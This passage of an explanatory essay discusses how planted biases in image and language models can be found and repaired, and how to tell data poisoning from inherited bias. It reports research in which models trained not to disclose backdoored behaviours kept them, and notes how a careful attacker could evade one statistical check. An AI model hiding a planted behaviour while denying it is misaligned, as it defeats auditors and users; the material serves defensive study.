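Rebalancing requires the developer to know which feature is wrong. According to *RAIGen*, existing methods for reducing bias in diffusion models all assume the developer knows this. *AutoDebias* tries to avoid that assumption by having the question-answering model suggest attributes that would offset each bias it finds.

A developer can also dilute the bias with trusted data, but this can take many photographs. The poisoned hospital collection has 380 men among 400 doctors. Bringing the share of men down to 55 per cent would take 3,200 trusted photographs of doctors, half of them women. Adding 360 photographs of women doctors would make the numbers equal, but the developer has to know about the bias, and the additions change the overall shares of women and doctors.

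Retraining from scratch on only trusted data removes the poison completely, if there is enough of it. Fine-tuning the poisoned model on a smaller trusted set takes less compute. The backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments gradually weakened during further training on clean text, but those results don't establish how quickly a planted association without a trigger would fade. The trusted set would also need examples of the affected features, or fine-tuning would do little to correct the bias.

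Later alignment training does not reliably remove a planted bias. The preferences and false facts that Zhang and colleagues planted in pre-training survived it, and in OLMo 2 it introduced the harmful answers. Training can also hide a behaviour without removing it. When the *AuditBench* models were trained not to disclose their behaviours, disclosure became much less likely, but the behaviours remained. Similarly, training a model to deny that it favours male doctors may change what it says about the bias without changing the pictures it generates.

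After a repair, the developer has to measure the bias again, preferably with prompts that were not used in the repair. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* suggests using its search method for this.

### Who decides the honest rate

Suppose women make up 45 per cent of a country's doctors, but only 30 per cent of the doctors in photographs on its websites. A developer could aim for 30 per cent to match the photographs, 45 per cent to match the profession, or 50 per cent to show men and women equally. An attacker who moves the model from 30 to 45 per cent makes it more accurate about the profession, but has still tampered with it.

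An auditor testing for tampering needs the rate that the model would have learned from the unaltered data, however skewed those data were. If the question is whether the output is acceptable, somebody has to choose a target rate, because it can't be determined by measurement. The makeup of a profession varies by country, so a model with users in many countries has no single real-world rate to match. Whoever sets the target also gains some of the attacker's power to bias the output for every user. Publishing the target before the audit at least lets outsiders object to it and check whether the model meets it.

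The choice is easier when developers have an independent record of the truth, such as the knowledge graph that Alber and colleagues used to check medical claims. To compare two printers, a developer could use reliability tests, but buyers also care about price and size. Recommending the two brands equally often would also be a policy, and a poor one if one printer is much worse.

### Telling an attack from an inherited bias

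*Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) lists unbalanced data, biased human labelling and training settings among the ordinary causes of bias in image generators. A planted bias can look the same as an ordinary one in the pictures, so an investigator needs other evidence to tell them apart.

An investigator can start by comparing the model with other developers' models. The three generators that drew nurses mostly as women probably learned this from similar pictures on the web. If one model differs from several others, an attack on its data becomes more plausible, but so does an unusual dataset or training method. Agreement doesn't rule out an attack, because the models may have been trained on the same poisoned dataset.

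Earlier copies of the dataset are stronger evidence. An inherited bias should already be present in the first copy, while an attack on an existing dataset appears as a change between two copies, which the provenance record may link to one contributor. Unchanged totals can also be evidence of an attack. Replacing 360 of the 1,000 hospital photographs at random would usually change the number of men and the number of doctors by a few each. Both totals would stay the same in only about 1 in 1,000 such replacements, so a large change in the cells with no change in the totals suggests that someone planned it. A careful attacker could avoid this kind of detection by changing the totals slightly.

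A developer can rebalance the data without knowing who caused the bias. But if the evidence points to an attack, the developer has to check or remove everything the contributor supplied, because someone who planted one association may have planted others.
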